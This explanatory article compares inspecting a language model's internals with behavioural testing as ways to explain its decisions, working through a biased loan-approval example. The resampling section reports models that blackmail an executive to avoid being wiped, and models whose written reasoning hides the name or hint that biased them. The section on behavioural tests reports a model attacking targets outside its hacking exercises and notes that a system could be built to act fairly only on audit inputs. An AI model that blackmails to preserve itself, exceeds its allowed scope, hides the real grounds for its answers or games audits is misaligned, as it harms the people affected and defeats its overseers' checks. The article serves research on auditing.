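# Knowing why an AI system produced an output: inspecting its internals compared with judging its behaviour

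## What it means to know why a model gave an answer

Explaining an AI system's output means saying what caused it. A bank may need an explanation to justify a refusal, a regulator to investigate a complaint of discrimination, and an engineer to find out why a system did something nobody asked for. All of them can use behavioural evidence, which is what people can learn from the system's inputs and outputs alone. Those with access to the system's internals can also inspect the numbers it computes between input and output. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how they produce the output. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

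### How a language model turns text into output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as common words, parts of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Software splits the input into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's numbers with those of the tokens before it and transforms the result, so the numbers for "payment" come to include the information that the previous word was "missed". After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

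A model turns input into output using two sets of unlabelled numbers, called weights and activations. Weights are fixed by training, stay the same for every user, and determine how the model processes its input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. It has 93 layers, and a list of 7,168 numbers runs through them. Counting just one such list per layer, the model produces about 670,000 activations for a single token and about 670 million for a loan application of a thousand tokens.

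The probabilities are not yet an output. A further step draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding the unlikeliest candidates, and adds it to the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. Suppose a model that judges loan applications gives "Reject" a probability of 70 percent and "Approve" 30. Over many runs on the same application, about three in ten would end in approval. Part of the answer to "why did it reject this one?" is then plain chance, and what remains to explain is why the probability stood at 70 percent and not at 10. (Operators can have the software always take the likeliest token, which removes most of the chance.)

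Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, which become part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards. It can therefore influence the answer, but it is not guaranteed to mention all the other influences.

The weights come from training, in which the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Further training on example answers and human ratings turns the model into an assistant. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse applicants with high debts", so an investigator cannot find one by reading the source code, as they could with ordinary software. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand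 the mechanisms it produces.

### A cause makes a difference

Suppose a bank uses a language model as its loan officer. The model receives each application as text and replies "Approve" or "Reject". Researchers gave models this job in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), using 2,500 synthetic applications to look for factors that influence decisions but never appear in the chain of thought. Suppose one applicant earns €38,000 a year, still owes €9,000 on a car, missed one card payment two years ago, lives in a poor district and wants to borrow €15,000. The model rejects her. In the European Union, she may have a legal right to know why, and perhaps to a remedy that depends on the answer (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024).

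The philosopher David Lewis wrote, "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference", meaning a difference from what would have happened without it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). If someone says of an applicant that "the model rejected her because of the missed payment", this implies that the model would have approved her, or at least been more likely to, if her payment record had been clean and everything else had been the same. An investigator can test that prediction but has no way to check an explanation that implies no such prediction, even though it may satisfy the applicant.

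In this test, "without the missed payment" could mean deleting the line, replacing it with a clean record, or moving the date back ten years, and the model may respond differently to each. Deleting the line, for example, leaves a gap in the form that can itself look suspicious.

Testing factors one at a time can also miss causes when each is sufficient by itself. In a different case, the missed payment and the size of the loan might each be enough for a rejection. The model would still reject the application if either one were removed, so each, tested alone, would seem to make no difference. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a remedy from game theory called the Shapley value. It adds a factor to every possible combination of the other factors and averages the resulting differences.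 If a rejection scores 1 and an approval scores 0, adding the missed payment to an otherwise sound application changes the score by 1, and adding it to an application that already asks for too much changes it by 0. The average is ½, and the loan size also gets ½, which seems right. The drawback is the amount of computation, because *n* factors have 2ⁿ combinations and twenty factors already give more than a million.

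### Three questions inside "why"

Lewis's idea doesn't specify what to change. An investigator might change the application, the numbers inside the model, or the training that produced the model, and each gives "why" a different meaning. Separate research communities formed around these three approaches. Zhang and colleagues argue that the communities use much the same techniques (removing or altering something, estimating the effect of a small change with calculus, or fitting a simple linear model to the results) and differ mainly in what they score.

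**What in the input mattered?** To find out, the investigator changes one detail of the application at a time and checks how the output changes. Suppose the model initially gives a 70 percent probability of rejection. A clean payment record lowers it to 60 percent, paying off the car changes nothing, and moving the applicant to a richer district lowers it to 20 percent, so the district mattered most. If the district is a proxy for ethnicity, this may be enough for a complaint, and the applicant's lawyer may not need to know how the model arrived at the result.

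**What inside the model carried the effect?** The name of the district affects the verdict, so something in the activations must connect them. The model may be using the district to guess the applicant's savings, or to guess her ethnic background. Both guesses might lead to the same verdicts on every application the bank has on file, but a court might still treat them differently.

A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that represents something a person can name, such as "poor neighbourhood". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to test whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. If a probe reads ethnicity from the activations with high accuracy, the activations contain that information, but the model may not have used it, since probes, as Sharkey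 and colleagues stress, detect correlations and not causal variables. To find out whether the model used it, researchers have to suppress the pattern and see whether the output changes.

**What in training made the model that way?** The training text may have contained years of lending decisions that went against people from this district, or human raters may have preferred cautious verdicts in a later round of training. In principle, researchers could test this by leaving some documents out, training the model again and comparing the results. Doing this for each document would take too much computation with a large model, so they use approximations. One of these, the influence function, estimates how the weights would have differed without a given document, but its mathematics assumes a better-behaved training problem than a neural network's.

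If a model rejects a woman's loan application, the explanations "because of her district", "because a feature for poor neighbourhoods raised the probability of rejection" and "because of the lending records in its training text" can all be true. People who offer them as competing explanations are usually answering different questions.

Scope is another source of confusion. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made one particular decision from how it solves a whole class of problems. The applicant wants to know about her own case, while a bank deciding whether to keep the model wants to know how it makes lending decisions in general. Her case could mislead the bank, because the district might have changed the outcome for her but matter in few other decisions.

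### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank asks the model for its reasons, and the model writes that the applicant's existing debts were high for her income. Any loan officer would find this plausible, but paying off her car loan did not change the model's decision.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The remark about debts is plausible but unfaithful. If the model rejected the applicant because her form gave the district in capital letters, that explanation would be faithful, but hardly anyone would believe it.

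Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. The bank is in a similar position. Its compliance staff might be suspicious of a bare "Reject", but a sensible-sounding reason about debts gives them grounds to close the file.

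For the same reason, one cannot measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems good. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who knew how the model had decided would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's work does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for each decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right and their results improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility.

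An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn" and that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary with the model, the task and the individual input. Several formal scores are meant to measure it. In practice, the bank has to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough to base a decision on.

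We also have to say what the explanation should be faithful to. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps match the model's. Suppose the rule "reject when debts exceed 40 percent of income" agrees with the model on every past application, but only because the heavily indebted applicants all lived in a few poor districts. The rule is faithful by the looser standard of matching outputs. If the model actually decides by district, the rule will wrongly predict its decision for the first applicant from one of those districts who owes little, and the applicant in this example may be that person.

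*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on a recent method that turns activations into readable text, argues that a check on an explanation is worthless unless it could also refute the explanation. In practice, this means using the explanation to predict what the model would do if something were different, then intervening to make that change and comparing the result with the prediction. Such a test again treats a cause as something that makes a difference to the outcome.

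### What an investigator can reach

Few investigators have everything they would like. What they hold decides which questions they can take up.

| What the investigator has | The question it opens |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Which changes to the application change the verdict? |
| Written reasoning | Which grounds does the model put in writing, and do they fit its verdicts? |
| Activations | What information about the applicant is present inside the model, and at which layer? |
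| Weights | Does the verdict change when one reruns the model and alters a feature on the way? |
| Training data | Which documents or ratings could have taught the model to decide like this? |

Researchers more often write about black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define the last two differently. They agree that black-box access means access to inputs and outputs only. For Casper and colleagues, grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, for instance some activations or the probabilities behind each token. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the same term for an investigator who has logs, prompts and configuration files but no view of the internals. They count training data as part of white-box access. Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", and *From Transparency to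 Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that white-box access typically excludes it. So if a bank says only that its auditors had white-box access, it is unclear whether they could look into the training question.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats a system's outputs as the minimum for any audit, because they are concrete evidence about the system actually in use, and because an auditor can give a model the same loan application repeatedly, which is hard to do with a human loan officer. Casper and colleagues think outputs alone are too little for a rigorous audit. They warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have a bias in its underlying reasoning.

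Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the differences with an invented incident. A financial firm runs an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts, the logs and the documents that the assistant consults, so it can replay events and find out whether someone planted a corrupt document. It cannot look inside the model, but the company that made the model can, and that company can also test whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from them, with less confidence. The regulator can run experiments by querying the model, but providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so the version it tests may not be the one that misled the clients.

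## What can be inspected in an AI system but not in a person

Suppose the bank had employed a human loan officer, and she had rejected the same applicant. An investigator could ask for her reasons, read her notes and compare her other decisions. But nobody could return her to the moment of the decision, with no memory of having made it, and hand her the same application from a richer district. With a model, an investigator can do just that, and can also record what happens inside. The case for inspecting AI systems rests on this difference. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

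1. To know why a decision came out as it did, one has to know what would have changed it.
2. With people, investigators can rarely run the experiment that would settle this, and the reasons people give are an unreliable substitute.
3. With a model, investigators can record every activation, repeat the run, alter any part of it and compare the results.
4. So investigators can establish causes in a model that they could only infer in a person.

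The conclusion is about what is possible in principle. In practice, investigators also need access to the model and a way to interpret what they record.

### Recording, repeating and altering a run

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial neural networks, explains why these networks are easier to study than brains. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, with noise, while the subject sees a limited number of things. Someone who has a network's weights can record all its artificial neurons (the units that compute its activations) on millions of inputs, and can later record again from the same, unchanged network. Neuroscientists are also still trying to map which neurons connect to which, and even a complete map would not show how strong the connections are, whereas an artificial network's weights are its connection strengths.

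Researchers can also easily intervene in a network by switching a neuron off, forcing it to a chosen value or editing a single connection. Copies are exact, so groups at different institutions can study the same network and build on each other's findings. In brain research, a probe cannot stay in place indefinitely, and human subjects are available only for a limited time. In the loan case, an investigator could run two copies of the model on the same application and suppress one feature in one of them. If two untouched copies would have agreed, any difference between the verdicts must be due to the suppressed feature.

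The same prompt can produce different answers even when the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. In a close case, an applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

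Engineers can fix this by making the chip add in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this fix to SGLang, a free program for running language models. A different chip or software version may still give a different result. So an investigator who has the weights and keeps the same chip and software can repeat a run exactly, while a customer of an online service usually has to repeat a question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

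### How well people know their own reasons

Much of the evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from psychology experiments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known one, in which interviewers running what looked like a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

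In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide. When asked whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third said they probably had. Even these reports may have been guesses, because for some pairs many more students reported an influence than the pair could have affected.

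These experiments don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. They found the position effect by accident, though, after trying to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the stocking study is about the causes of a decision, not the process of deciding, so it doesn't show that introspection of that process is untrustworthy. This may well be right, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what caused a loan refusal.

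Another limitation of the stocking study is that it shows position influenced the group, but not which of the 52 people it influenced. Some of them may have had good reasons for their choice. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals' explanations. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

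Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26 percent. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons given for the swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those given for the others. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Psychologists call a fluent, sincere but false account like this a confabulation.

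Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some trace of the real decision survived. The experiment does not establish that ordinary explanations might be confabulations too, which Johansson and colleagues mention as a "radical" reading. A loan officer who has spent an hour on a file probably knows more about her reasons than someone who has glanced at two faces knows about theirs, but her confidence and the detail of her account don't show whether she is right. Language models can misreport their reasons too, but investigators have other ways to check a model's reasons.

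### Proving discrimination

Uncertainty about people's reasons makes discrimination hard to prove. A manager may lie about why he rejected a woman, or may sincerely not know. Statistics on past decisions often cannot settle the question either. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might have mattered, there are too few cases to show whether it treated equally qualified people alike. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that proof should be easier when an algorithm makes the decision. An investigator can change one characteristic of an applicant and see whether the algorithm's decision changes, whereas a manager can only guess whether he would have decided differently.

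Their argument depends on separating two algorithms: the "screener", which scores applicants, and the "trainer", which uses past data to produce the screener. People make the important choices when they set up the trainer: which outcome it should predict, what information it receives and which past cases it learns from. If a police force trains it to predict arrests, for instance, the screener will favour recruits who make many arrests over recruits who get on well with the community. With access to the stored records, investigators can work out how much of a gap between men and women comes from each choice and how much reflects differences that existed beforehand. They can also repeat the training. If they easily get a much more accurate screener from the same data, the firm may have made its own worse on purpose.

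This supports only part of the case for inspection. Kleinberg and colleagues say that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code. Their proposal relies on training records and experiments with outputs, and doesn't require anyone to understand the activations. The proposal also fits a language model less well than the systems they had in mind. Their typical trainer uses something like a spreadsheet of past workers and how well each performed. The bank's model learned from an enormous body of text before it processed any loan applications, and its developer may never have chosen "repays the loan" as the outcome to predict. Changing the applicant's district is just as easy with this model, but finding the training choice that made the district matter is much harder.

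The legal benefits also depend on rules that require companies to store the training data and all the components of the system, and to let investigators examine and experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

### The double-standard debate

Since people know so little about their own reasons, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) think it is unfair to demand more of machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* points out that officials justify decisions with a few sentences, and nobody asks them to account for the brain processes involved. It quotes a researcher's remark that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one, though appearance is unlikely to be among the official reasons. A British House of Lords committee,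 however, recommended in 2018 that AI systems with a substantial impact on people's lives should not be used unless they could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worry that this would keep the most capable systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain a thing's behaviour physically, by how its parts work together, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. If Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, a catalogue of her brain states would add nothing that her friends want to know. For AI decisions too, Zerilli and colleagues prefer explanations that resemble reasons over descriptions of a system's "architectural innards".

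Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. Knowing that the design relied heavily on one sensor, and that the sensor had failed, would help prevent another crash. Saying that the aircraft's stabilising software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down leaves this out. They also point out that Zerilli and colleagues consider transparency desirable. If decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, and algorithms can feasibly be made more transparent than people, then there is a default reason to make them so. Designers also have more control over an algorithm than anyone has over another person's brain, and so more responsibility for what it does. Another possible reason, which Günther and Kasirzadeh mention but do not develop, is that people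 have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection.

Another philosopher, Hill, is willing to grant in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that humans and AI systems are equally opaque, but he denies that this makes them equally acceptable. People's hidden processes are much alike, and we have long experience of what they lead to. AI systems learn from very different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for.

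Part of this disagreement is about who wants the explanation. The rejected applicant may be best served by a reason she can understand and dispute, as Zerilli and colleagues say. But someone has to check whether that reason is faithful, and asking for more reasons of the same kind doesn't help with that. Zerilli and colleagues concede that "utility and truth are not the same things", and an investigator needs the truth.

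### Why complete access is not enough

A more serious problem for the argument is that someone could record everything in a system, alter any part of it, and still not understand how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a chip that engineers already understood as if it were a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer, and a close variant of it ran the Atari games console. Other researchers had reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all the wiring between them from microscope photographs. A simulation of the chip could run three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

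Most computer science students learn how a processor chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to this explanation.

The researchers removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped just one game, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that a transistor was specialised for Donkey Kong. Transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, and one game may need a step that another does not.

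This is a problem for the idea that a cause is whatever makes a difference. "Without this transistor, Donkey Kong would not have started" is true, but it explains almost nothing about how the chip runs the game and would be a poor guide to which transistors a fourth game needs. Similarly, an investigator could find a single number inside the bank's model whose removal reverses the decision on one applicant, and learn very little about how the model evaluates loans.

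The other methods did no better:

- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.
- Some transistors were active in step with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neurons respond to an image, but the ones that Jonas and Kording picked out had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- Pairs of transistors looked almost independent of each other, yet treating them all as independent gave badly wrong predictions for larger groups.
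- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another found some real connections and missed others.
- A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important, but finding them did not show how the chip processes information.

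The last result has the same limit as a probe that reads ethnicity from a model's activations. Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain.

One reply to this objection is that Jonas and Kording tried very few of the experiments they could have run on their simulated chip. They watched three games start up and never gave the chip a simpler program of their own. They suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. The usual reply is that researchers can experiment more easily and in finer detail on artificial networks than on brains. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Jonas and Kording could also do whatever they liked to their chip.

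That kind of experiment is easy to run on a language model. An investigator can write a thousand applications that differ only in the district and compare the activations. Researchers can also construct inputs to test a specific idea. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes a method for image-recognition networks that starts with random noise and adjusts it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. If the neuron seems to detect dogs' heads, the picture may show a whole head or only an ear, which helps researchers separate what the neuron detects from what usually appears with it.

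The essay also cites researchers who rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and spliced their version into the original. Jonas and Kording suggest a similar test as one possible standard for understanding a part, which is to describe it so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. The researchers came close to meeting that standard for part of one network, though the network is small compared with current ones. Language models are far larger, and researchers disagree about how easily their individual neurons can be interpreted. Investigators with complete access to a model can test an explanation, but they still have to think of the right one.

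### Answering for one's reasons

If a human loan officer says that she refused an applicant because of the applicant's debts, her colleagues will expect her to treat the next indebted applicant the same way, and she will probably try to. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that this can make people more transparent than AI systems, even when their reasons begin as guesswork, because people who state a reason often commit themselves to it and then regulate their behaviour to match. He contrasts this with programs such as LIME, which explains another system's decision by making small changes to the input and fitting a simple model to the results. LIME may report that debts were decisive, but its report doesn't make the system base its next decision on debts.

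Peters claims only that this is sometimes true and leaves open whether people or machines are more transparent overall. His claim also mainly concerns what people will do after giving a reason. If the officer really refused the applicant because of her district, a later resolve to judge by debts does not change the reason for that refusal. An investigator can test directly whether the stated reason predicts the model's decisions on the next hundred applications.

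Language models have also changed since Peters wrote. When a model writes a chain of thought, a stated reason can influence the decision that follows. That reason ordinarily doesn't affect the next application, because the model processes it without having seen the last one. Someone at the bank would have to be responsible for consistency between applicants, and could use the same tests to check it.

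### Who gets to look

Most people affected by a model's decision will never be able to inspect the model. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, examines several objections to making such systems fully public: people whose records are in the data could lose their privacy, applicants could learn to game the system, and companies could lose their competitive edge. De Laat concludes that, at least for the time being, the only feasible option is full transparency for oversight bodies alone. An inspector could then check the bank's explanation, but the applicant would have to trust the inspector.

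If the bank uses a model with published weights, such as Kimi K3, outside researchers with enough computing power can run all the experiments described here on it. To reproduce a particular decision, they would also need the instructions the bank gave the model. Findings about an open model may not hold for a closed one. With a closed model, outsiders who can submit applications can still change the district and compare the verdicts. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to run this experiment on a manager but could not.

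## Testing by behaviour: changing the input and watching the output

An investigator who can only submit applications and read the verdicts can still learn a lot about why the bank's model rejects people. She first lists possible causes. The model may be rejecting an applicant because of the applicant's debts, missed payment, district, or name, which hints at ethnic background. Under each hypothesis, a different change to the form would alter the verdict. So the investigator changes one thing, leaves everything else as it was, and compares the outputs.

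### A test with 200 pairs of applications

Suppose she wants to know whether applicants' names affect the model's decisions. She submits each of 200 applications twice, once under a name common in the country's ethnic majority and once under a name common in a minority. The two decisions agree in 160 pairs. In 30 pairs the model approves the application under the majority name and rejects it under the minority name, and in 10 pairs it does the reverse. The minority names therefore lead to 20 fewer approvals in 200, a drop of 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points.

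Chance alone could produce some of these reversals, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and may give two different verdicts on the same form. But if the name made no difference, each reversal would be equally likely to favour either name, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that 40 tosses split 30 to 10 or more unevenly is about 0.2 percent, so the names very probably influence the verdicts. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test, and it ignores the 160 pairs whose verdicts agree because they favour neither name. The probability doesn't measure the size of the effect. The same 30 and 10 reversals among 20,000 pairs would give the same probability, but the effect would be only a tenth of a percentage point.

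The investigator now has good evidence that names cause some rejections among applications like these. She doesn't know which of the 30 applicants the name harmed, since some of those reversals were probably chance. She can find out more about any one of them by submitting that form a hundred times under each name, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with their shoppers. She also doesn't know what the model is responding to in the names, which might be ethnicity, a guess about wealth, or unfamiliar spelling. Debts could still affect the model's decisions far more than names do.

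In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept the résumé the same and varied the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight prompts on which the model's answers varied between runs, averaging 46 percent yes. They then used the model's written reasoning to study how the name affected its answer.

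### Resampling from a chosen point

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, an investigator can also change the text it has written so far. In resampling, she keeps only the part of a transcript before a chosen point and has the model continue from there many times. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations end in rejection when they start just before a certain sentence, and 90 of 100 when they start just after it. That sentence, or the idea in it, strongly influenced the decision. If the numbers are 88 and 90, the decision was nearly settled before that sentence.

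For each résumé and name, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought, resampled once from every sentence and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified made a "no" much more likely. Remarks about strengths irrelevant to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often hurt the candidate too. The chains of thought almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but the name changed how often these influential sentences appeared. In a separate statistical analysis, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference between Black women and White men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

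Removing a sentence is difficult because the model may write the same thing again. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, notes that the preceding text sometimes strongly constrains what the model writes next. Its remedy is to count only continuations in which the replacement sentence means something different. Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the idea is also absent from the rest of the transcript.

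Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant at a consulting firm learns from company emails that an executive will wipe it at 5pm, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. Their reasoning may include sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take for the motive. The researchers took 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. It took one to four attempts to remove the sentences about survival, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The researchers call this suggestive, not definitive, because a model could be influenced by a goal that it doesn't write down.

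Investigators can also get misleading results by writing the replacement text themselves. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the blackmail. The models' reasoning often continued as if the handwritten sentences weren't there, or quickly moved on from them. An investigator who tried only handwritten sentences might conclude that the written reasoning didn't matter.

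A similar experiment traced the influence of a hint. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 transcripts in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one more sentence each time. The model chose the professor's answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small steps, so an investigator looking for a single false sentence would probably not have found one.

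Resampling from the middle of a reply works only if the model will continue a half-finished text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that outside users generally cannot resample this way with its recent models. They can only have the model write the whole reply again.

### LIME and SHAP

An application may contain dozens of details, and a list of separate test results is hard to turn into an explanation. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, summarise many such tests on a single case. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on many variants of one application, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the original. Researchers call the formula a local surrogate because it approximates the model near that input.

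For the applicant rejected earlier, the formula might start from a 70 percent probability of rejection, subtract 10 points for a clean payment record, subtract 50 for a richer district and subtract nothing for paying off the car. If both the record and the district changed, it would predict 10 percent. If the model actually gives 15 percent, the formula is slightly wrong even for this applicant, and it may be badly wrong for one with a different income.

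SHAP uses the Shapley value to divide the output among the inputs. Compare the applicant with someone who has a clean record and lives in the richer district, but is otherwise identical:

| District | Payment record | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Richer | Clean | 15% |
| Richer | Missed payment | 20% |
| Poor | Clean | 60% |
| Poor | Missed payment | 70% |

The poor district adds 45 points when the record is clean and 50 when it isn't, so its share is the average, 47.5 points. The missed payment adds 5 or 10, depending on the district, so its share is 7.5. The two shares add up to the 55-point difference between the two applicants. With many inputs, SHAP estimates the averages from a sample of the combinations. The shares also depend on who the applicant is compared with. If the investigator had chosen someone from the same district, the district's share would have been zero.

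Both methods describe the model's behaviour, not how it reached its verdict. Their artificial variants can also be unlike any real application, such as one from a retired 19-year-old. Casper and colleagues warn that such methods often fail to identify causes reliably and can be exploited to hide a harmful system. For example, a dishonest developer could build a system that detects the artificial variants and treats only those fairly.

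### What behaviour settles

Behavioural tests work best for finding out whether a particular input matters, and how often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Comparing the two rates shows that the wording made a large difference, without any need to inspect the model's internals.

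Behaviour is also a good guide to what a model will do in similar cases. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It had Astra write a new last turn for each conversation, leaving the earlier turns unchanged, while another program simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about internal use, because outside customers set different tasks.

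*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists other advantages of testing outputs. The tests work on any system, whatever its design, and avoid some of the risks of giving auditors deeper access. According to the paper, their results are also guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

If a cause is something that makes a difference, an investigator can find causes by changing inputs and recording how the output changes. One could argue that an explanation needs to do nothing more, provided she knows how the model behaves on every relevant input, though in practice she has tested only some of them. With that knowledge, the bank could predict the next verdict and the applicant could learn what she would have to change, which is what each of them wants. If two accounts of the model's internals implied the same verdict for every possible applicant, choosing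 between them would help neither the bank nor the applicant. Zerilli and colleagues come close to this view in preferring reasons to "innards".

### Two mechanisms, one set of results

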